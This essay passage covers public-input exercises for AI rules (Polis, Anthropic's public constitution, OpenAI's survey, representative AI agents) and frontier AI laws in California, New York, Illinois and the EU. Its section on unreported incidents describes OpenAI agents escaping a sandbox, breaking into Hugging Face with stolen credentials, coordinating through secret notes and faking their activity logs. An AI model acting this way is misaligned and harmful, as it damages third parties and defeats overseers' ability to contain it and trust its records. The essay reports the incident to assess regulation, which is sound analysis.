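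The added 1 and 2 prevent a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. If only one member of a group has voted on a statement, and that person agreed, the estimate is two-thirds instead of 100 percent. Passes count as votes cast, so they lower the estimate. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together to get the statement's *group-aware consensus*, a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose 996 people vote on two statements about a chatbot and fall into a large group and a small one.

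| Statement | Large group (798 votes) | Small group (198 votes) | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It should refuse to joke about politicians | 759 agree: 760 ÷ 800 = 0.95 | 39 agree: 40 ÷ 200 = 0.20 | 80% | 0.19 |
| It should explain why it refuses a request | 519 agree: 520 ÷ 800 = 0.65 | 129 agree: 130 ÷ 200 = 0.65 | 65% | 0.42 |

The ban on jokes would easily win an ordinary vote, but it scores less than half as much as the other statement because most of the small group rejects it.

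Scoring agreement by group protects minorities from having a majority's preferences imposed on them. It also gives a small group as much influence over the score as a large one, so a few organised people could block a popular idea if they managed to form their own group. Scores also fall as the number of groups rises, so three groups that each agreed at 65 percent would produce a score of only 0.27. Because Polis rewards agreement, it is better at finding common ground than at settling disagreements.

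### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to guide technology, used Polis to write a constitution for an AI model. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened to the answers.

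The 1,002 participants roughly matched American adults in age, gender, income and region. The organisers excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. That may have left out a sizeable part of the public, since only 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

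The researchers then made many choices of their own. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report crimes, which left 275 statements. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723. Because Polis had found two opinion groups, a statement needed support from about 85 percent of each group to reach that score, or more from one to offset less from the other.

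To use the statements in training, the researchers turned them into instructions for choosing between answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". An AI model used these instructions to pick the better answer in each pair, and training made the new model more likely to produce answers like the ones picked. The researchers trained a second model in exactly the same way but with Anthropic's own constitution, so any consistent difference between the two models should come from the principles.

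The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It was also more likely than Anthropic's to describe what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

The public's model showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, including age, religion and disability. The two scored about the same on language and mathematics tests, and people who tried both found them about equally helpful and harmless. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer.

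The model with the public's constitution gave answers to opinion polls that were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. A public that values impartiality might want this, which shows why copying people's opinions is different from following their wishes about how an AI should behave.

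The experiment is good evidence that public principles can change a model without making it less capable, but weaker evidence that the model followed them, because the researchers had no direct way to measure that. The Odyssean Institute, a group that promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, doubts that participants knew enough, citing vague statements such as "AI should be more convenient". It also points out that the constitution affects only part of training.

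Broad agreement on a principle can hide disagreement about its meaning. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho, 2026) examined open-ended comments in a large collection of people's feedback on AI models. Nearly everyone seemed to value truthfulness, but their definitions varied and sometimes conflicted. People openly disagreed about how human-like a model should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. A high score on Polis would not show whether two groups had agreed to the same sentence for incompatible reasons.

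Critics also object to how the process treats people who disagree. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the chosen principles govern the model even for users who rejected them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) observes that the process offers no formal guarantees, and recommends borrowing from voting rules that elect several winners. Some of these rules guarantee proportional representation, so a united fifth of the voters would choose about a fifth of the principles. Minorities would then have some principles of their own, not only those that everyone else accepts. But a model cannot easily follow contradictory principles, which Polis largely avoids by leaving out whatever one group strongly dislikes.

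Anthropic used one of the public's principles in a deployed model, as Ovadya and colleagues note, but did not adopt the whole public constitution for its products. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) records that the constitution for Claude 3, released in 2024, gained a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, which Anthropic said at the time came from this project. One principle is a small result from 1,002 people's work, although Anthropic's constitution already contained about half of what they had asked for.

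### OpenAI's survey and its Model Spec

In 2023, OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme funded ten outside teams to develop and test ways of collecting the public's views. OpenAI then ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people. According to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, these studies informed some changes to the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave.

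OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that summer, a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot on subjects where reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec. Ranking answers is easier than judging abstract principles, and it could expose the differences in meaning that Sepúlveda Coelho found.

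OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

The 80 percent figure does not prove that the public endorses the Model Spec. The AI model had already learned from data about human preferences, which might partly explain why it agreed with people. The Model Spec is also open to interpretation, so another model might have ranked the answers differently. OpenAI chose the requests, and a different set could have produced more or less agreement.

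OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the rankings, drafted changes and tested whether they increased agreement. In the other, a researcher read people's answers and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed subtleties that the AI model missed, such as how people want a chatbot to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, but could not have read the answers of a much larger group. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether they would have thought the proposals reflected their views.

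Staff then decided which proposals to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports how they treated three of them:

- **Political content for a general audience.** OpenAI adopted a clarification that its models may write such content whatever the topic.
- **Political content tailored to particular people.** Participants gave this substantial support, but OpenAI rejected it because someone could use it for political targeting on a large scale.
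- **Erotica for consenting adults.** Participants supported this too, but OpenAI postponed a decision until it had done more research and product development.

The company therefore accepted a clarification of its existing principles and held back on two larger changes. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of authority. This gives the public the least influence over the rules that users cannot override, including those meant to prevent catastrophes.

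OpenAI's refusal to write tailored political messages was still reasonable. Participants compared four answers to one request, so they saw one user getting help with a message, not thousands of campaigns doing the same. The experiments on persuasive chatbots give OpenAI some reason to worry about such campaigns, although tailoring added little to the chatbots' effect. An assembly that had heard this evidence might have agreed with the company. The participants never considered it, so their support was weak grounds for a binding rule.

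OpenAI still says it is investing in collective alignment. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) reports that public feedback has led to many changes to the Spec since 2024. That feedback includes online forms and published criticism as well as organised surveys. Revisions also result from problems that staff find, new safety policies and new products. Employees from across the company approve the final text.

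### AI agents that argue for people

Few people have time to join a long discussion of every AI policy. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could take part on their behalf. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. In their system, each person is interviewed by an agent that then speaks for them in a discussion with other people's agents, while a neutral agent drafts and revises the group's policy.

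The researchers first tried the system on 1,000 discussions among agents that represented imaginary people. The agents wrote policies for controlling "swarms" of AI agents, such as protecting an agent that reported another's misconduct, much as the law protects human whistleblowers. But every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity because the agents had already agreed. The researchers concluded that the policies were too easy to accept. They had later groups divide a fixed budget among four priorities instead, so that more money for one meant less for another and vague wording could no longer hide disagreements.

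This also let them measure how closely the result matched what each person wanted. They added up the differences between the person's preferred budget and the group's, then subtracted half the total from 100. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the group chose 25 percent for each priority, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half of their total is 20, so the match would be 80.

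In almost 6,000 further discussions among agents for imaginary people, the agents reliably moved the budget towards their own person's preferences. An agent had more influence if it spoke later, or if its person told it to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Telling an agent to rely more on logic than on personal stories made no clear difference.

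These results are a serious problem for any official use. Citizens in an election have equal votes, but here a person who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a more persuasive one, would have more say. The organisers could give everyone the same model and limit the length of messages, but they would find it harder to stop people from telling their agents to be stubborn.

The researchers then recruited real people, 746 of whom passed an attention check. Each tried three ways of setting a budget for AI safety and rated them on a ten-point scale. On average, participants gave 7.6 to joining a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 to sending an agent to a discussion, and 6.1 to telling one AI model their views and letting it decide.

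Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between telling a single model and taking part in person, which matches their general satisfaction questionnaire. The agents closed about 58 percent of the gap in the direct comparison of the three methods and about 40 percent in ratings taken during the process. Participants considered the agents' discussion almost as fair as taking part themselves.

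People generally thought that their agents had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said themselves, though one participant felt that "my agent was steamrolled". This is encouraging, but it only shows that people felt well represented, which is easier to achieve than good representation. A stricter test would compare each agent's choices with those the person it represented would have made after hearing the same arguments.

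The study gives some reason to expect a difference. After their agents had finished, participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points. Some of that change may be random, since people seldom give the same numbers twice. But if participants had learned something from the discussion, an agent that followed the first interview would have defended a position its person no longer held. An agent could deal with this by checking with its person before the final decision.

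Other surveys suggest many people would not want to hand over this role. The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, a series in which people answer questions and vote on one another's ideas. Its ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. Only 27 percent would be comfortable letting an AI represent their arguments, and 9.5 percent would be comfortable letting one attend a meeting in their place. Half wanted AI to help them understand community decisions but wanted to make those decisions themselves, while 4 percent wanted AI to decide for them.

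The participants came from an online recruitment service, and two-thirds were under 35, so these figures do not represent the world's population. The participants were probably more comfortable with technology than a random sample would be, which makes their reluctance more striking. Those in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues had seen an agent work before they judged it, and familiarity may make people more willing to use one.

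Lack of time kept some people out of public decisions, but nearly half of those in the Global Dialogue said a main obstacle was that their view would not change anything. AI agents could make it easier to take part, but they would not solve that problem if officials or companies ignored the result.

### How much power the public had

The Democracy Levels framework, devised by Ovadya and colleagues, helps to compare these exercises on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1 the public only gives advice. It gains real power from level 2, where its decision stands unless the organisation overrides it through a procedure set in advance. Ovadya and colleagues rated Anthropic's exercise themselves, and the other ratings in the table apply their definitions.

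| Exercise | How people joined | What they did | Who decided what to do with the result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government consultations | Anyone could comment | Wrote comments | The ministry or agency | 1 |
| Belgium's panel | By lot | Deliberated and advised | Governments | 1 |
| Taiwan's assembly | Random invitation, then selection | Deliberated and advised | The ministry and legislature | 1 |
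| Anthropic's constitution | Representative sample | Proposed and voted on principles | Anthropic | 1 |
| OpenAI's survey | Recruited in 19 countries | Ranked answers | OpenAI | 1 |
| AI agents | Recruited online | Divided imaginary budgets | Nobody | 0 |
| Global Dialogues | Recruited online | Answered and voted | Nobody | 0 |

None of these exercises reached level 2, so formal power does not explain why their effects ranged from almost nothing in Colombia to a new law in Taiwan. The effect was larger when the organiser had a decision to make soon and wanted help with it, which leaves the public dependent on the organiser's goodwill.

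The Odyssean Institute criticises the companies' exercises more harshly. It says OpenAI's programme resembles "market research masquerading as a public good", because the company asked for advice without giving up any control and kept the programme separate from its decisions about releasing models. Himmelreich's objection that participation can duplicate existing institutions adds to this concern, since a company could point to a survey when legislators proposed a binding rule.

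The choice of questions supports the criticism. Anthropic asked the public for rules for a chatbot, and OpenAI asked people to compare a chatbot's answers. Neither asked whether the company should release a model that had failed a safety test, or how long it should test a model before release. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for deciding democratically is strongest when a decision affects outsiders, people cannot easily opt out, and the consequences are large. They give safety thresholds for releasing more capable models as an example. By that standard, companies have consulted the public on some of the less important questions.

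Ovadya and colleagues reply, with some justification, that early exercises build the knowledge and skills that binding ones will need. Before 2023, nobody had publicly shown that a company could collect principles from a representative group and train a model on them without making it less capable. A company that had promised to obey its first survey might have had to follow a bad rule, such as one allowing tailored political propaganda. OpenAI and Anthropic also published their data, so outsiders can check their work and improve on it.

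A company can also bind itself. Meta has to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues rate at level 4. But the board's members do not represent the public, and its broader policy advice is not binding. Meta's Community Forums on AI aim to be representative but only inform the company's decisions. Meta could combine binding decisions with representative panels.

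The argument that these exercises are practice for something better becomes less convincing each time a company repeats them without giving up more power. Anthropic's 2023 experiment and OpenAI's larger 2025 survey both stayed at level 1. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic's process could have reached level 2 if the company had fixed its rules for editing, accepting and rejecting the public's principles beforehand, so technical difficulty is not a good excuse for going no further. OpenAI could do the same before its next survey by publishing the grounds on which it may refuse a proposal and naming someone outside the company to check that it kept to them.

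## Whether law changes what developers do in time

Ignoring a law is riskier for a company than ignoring public advice, because the state can take the company to court. California's duties for frontier developers have applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. California's first year gives some evidence of whether such laws change how companies train and release models or only what they publish.

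### Safety frameworks hold companies to their own promises

California's SB 53 places its most extensive duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires each of them to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it weighs the risk and those measures before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, for example through a cyberattack that a model carried out without human supervision.

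The law can affect a release because the developer must also follow its framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that could help build a biological weapon until certain safeguards are ready. Before 2026, breaking that promise would have caused it some embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, developers write the promises they are held to. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Making promises enforceable may encourage companies to promise less. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding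 by the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. Competition could explain these changes as well as legal caution could, but SB 53 did not prevent them.

The penalty is also small. If keeping a promise would delay a model by a month and cost the company $100 million in sales, a $1 million fine for breaking it would be 1 percent of those sales. Damage to its reputation, or a finding of several violations, might deter the company more.

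An early dispute showed how hard it can be to enforce a rule that a company wrote for itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that its own framework required for models so capable of hacking. OpenAI denied this, saying the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

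SB 53 also requires companies to publish a report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A company might delay a model to avoid publishing a bad result. But it can publish the report on the day of release, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand.

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, so most of the published frameworks are not evidence that the law changed anything. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the law in December 2025, just before it took effect, but that is a new document rather than a new way of training models.

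The best example of a decision the law may have influenced is OpenAI's handling of its Astra model. As Fortune (2026) reported in August, the company said Astra had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model while it strengthened security. SB 53 gave OpenAI a legal reason to respect its own threshold. But the company had used such thresholds since 2023, and it had just disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it might well have paused without the law.

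### An attack that nobody had to report

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A report could lead officials to investigate, warn others or ask legislators for stricter rules, although it cannot undo the harm.

The attack on Hugging Face was the first big test of this duty. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. KQED reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one service connecting their closed test environment to the outside and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods. Mission Local adds that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left one another secret notes, and 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts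 of their activity logs.

An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 recognises only four kinds of critical incident:

- access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and does not occur in a test designed to produce it

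Nobody was hurt, and the agents were taking a test. The state could have argued that the exception for tests did not apply because OpenAI designed the test to produce hacking, not faked logs. But the state would still have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar breakouts. None of these incidents triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned of them only because the companies chose to disclose them, and it cannot know how many other companies stayed silent.

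This is a serious problem for the main argument in favour of the law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's dilemma of control, and sees SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on the law collecting the evidence that matters.

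Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the statute's annual review covers which models and companies the law applies to, not what counts as a critical incident. Legislators would have to change that definition themselves.

New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. In Illinois, a shorter deadline would not have helped with Hugging Face, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same four kinds of incident. New York's law is more flexible because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might therefore be able to fix some gaps without waiting for legislators.

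Voters will see little of what companies report. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from public records laws. California's emergency office will instead send legislators a yearly summary without company names, starting in January 2027.

### Employees and auditors

An employee may know that a company has broken its framework before anyone outside does. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation or a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

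This protection could affect a decision before release, since executives who plan to skip a promised test must consider who might report them. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An engineer who noticed a danger while working on a model's speed might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. The attorney general's first summary of employees' reports is due in January 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how often employees use the new protection.

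Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A first violation of the act can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

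Access on these terms would improve on what investigators of the Hugging Face attack were given. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine only 18 days of activity, though OpenAI had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. The two groups also had to agree not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. An Illinois auditor could ask about either if the company's framework covers it.

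The audit checks whether a company has complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, not whether a model is safe. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. An auditor might still change the next release by finding, for example, that staff had recorded a test as complete after running only half of it.

### Europe can order a model's withdrawal

The European Union has stronger tools. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These duties mostly produce documents, but developers of the most powerful models must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs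 to this group.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can test a model itself and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. SB 53 gives California's officials no such power. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

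Developers know about the Commission's powers during training, so those powers could influence a model before release. A code of practice explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but must still obey the Act. Signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, which fits the Hugging Face attack much better than California's definition does. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, and at least one of the models in the attack was unreleased. The Commission has also had its powers for only four months, so it is unclear whether it will use them against a large American company.

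### Suing over harm that has already happened

State attorneys general can also act against AI companies without a new AI law. Tech Policy Press reported that eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

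These cases concern what a model tells people, so they could affect training more directly than a duty to publish a framework. A settlement might require OpenAI to change how ChatGPT responds to suicidal teenagers and to let an outside expert check the result. Other developers might make similar changes to avoid being sued. Lawsuits are therefore a reasonable way to correct a widely used product, but they are poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe, because courts usually act after someone has been harmed and a large case can take years.

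California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is also investigating the Hugging Face attack. At the August hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law is meant to make companies more transparent, so a senior legislator should be able to tell whether they are complying.

### The legal calendar and the release calendar

The time between a proposal and a working duty varies a great deal.

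| Measure | Introduced or proposed | Adopted | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2025 | July 2026 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
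| White House Accord (voluntary) | – | September 2026 | December 2026 and January 2027 |

Some of the introduction dates are misleading because the bills were rewritten later. California's SB 53 gained its transparency duties only in July 2025, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, so those duties went from public draft to law in force in under six months. In Illinois, an amendment replaced the entire text of SB 315. According to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*, legislators passed the new version on May 29, 2026. The audits it requires begin 19 months after that.

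Companies release models faster than laws take effect. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in the year between SB 53's introduction and its first day in force. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, and by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Lifland and colleagues think AI will probably surpass the best human researchers in 2027, which would be before the first Illinois audit.

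Some of the delay is deliberate, as when New York postponed enforcement to give developers more time, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that new California laws usually take effect the following January, but legislators can make them take effect sooner with a two-thirds vote. A governor can also act quickly by issuing an executive order. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, within two months, policies on mandatory independent checks, emergency shutdown and broader incident reporting, but his order did not place a new duty on developers.

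Voluntary agreements can set earlier deadlines than laws do. Under the White House Accord, as Reuters reported on December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, a year before Illinois will require audits. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards are set. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that sponsors of the three state laws also asked leading companies in September to establish a voluntary, industry-wide safety pact.

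### When the public redirected other technologies

Public pressure has changed the course of powerful technologies before. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Scientists later found radioactive strontium from such tests in children's teeth. Protests grew in many countries, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of American women demonstrated against testing. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

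It helped that the harm was easy to understand and reached every family, that only a few governments tested nuclear weapons, and that each could detect the others' atmospheric tests from a distance. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened the leaders, so protest was not the only cause.

The public got rid of most of the fallout through the treaty, but the treaty did much less to slow the arms race. It allowed underground tests, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections to verify a ban. The United States conducted more tests after 1963 than before. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

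Shipments of genetically modified soybeans reached Europe in 1996, just as the crisis over "mad cow disease" was damaging trust in food regulators. Shoppers saw little benefit in the new crops, and several supermarket chains removed them from their own-brand products. The EU approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004, and later required labels. In 2015 it let member countries ban cultivation, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory.

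The policy worked because companies needed permission before selling a new crop and shoppers could easily buy something else. It also had drawbacks. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States, and farmers lost access to some useful varieties. But *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a large review by the US National Academies, found no evidence that foods from modified crops were riskier to eat than others. Europe also kept importing large amounts of modified soy for animal feed, so its rules changed what its own farmers grew more than what the world produced.

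AI shares some of these conditions. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and the security failures of 2026 gave the public a simple story of danger. But a dangerous training method is harder to detect from another country than an explosion in the atmosphere. Many people also like using AI, and most American developers need no permission to release a model. Opposition to data centres resembles both precedents, because people object to a harm they can see near home and local officials can refuse permission to build.

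### How far the rules reach

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three state laws cover effectively any major frontier developer in the world, since they apply to developers whose models are available to users in those states. Dougherty (2026) reports that legislators estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so few companies would leave to avoid publishing a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. Enforcement would be harder against a foreign company with no American offices, especially one that lets anyone download its models.

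International efforts are broader but weaker. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could help if companies define "serious" more broadly than California does. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

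Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Even if governments met his deadline, they would still have to adopt the framework and find a way to check compliance. The test ban needed only three governments to agree at first, yet it took nine years from the 1954 accident. For AI, an agreement between the United States and China would matter more than signatures from many other countries.

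### Which parts of the objection hold up

Current laws do not make models aligned, and people who consider political routes too indirect are right about that. No American frontier AI law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. The laws require companies to describe their precautions and follow them. No decision about training since January 2026 has clearly resulted from one of these laws.

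Laws can take effect before the incidents they are meant to address. California's SB 53 was in force months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not cover the attack because legislators had defined incidents too narrowly. They could broaden the definition in a single session. Timing is a more serious problem for audits, which begin in 2028, and for dangers inside a company, where a model can help build its successor before the public knows the first model exists. California already requires large developers to send it summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it cannot order them to stop that use.

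Europe can order a company to withdraw a model, which shows that a legislature can do more than require disclosure. An American law could require independent testers to approve a powerful model before a company uses it extensively in-house. That would answer much of the objection about timing, but the testers still could not prove that the model was safe.
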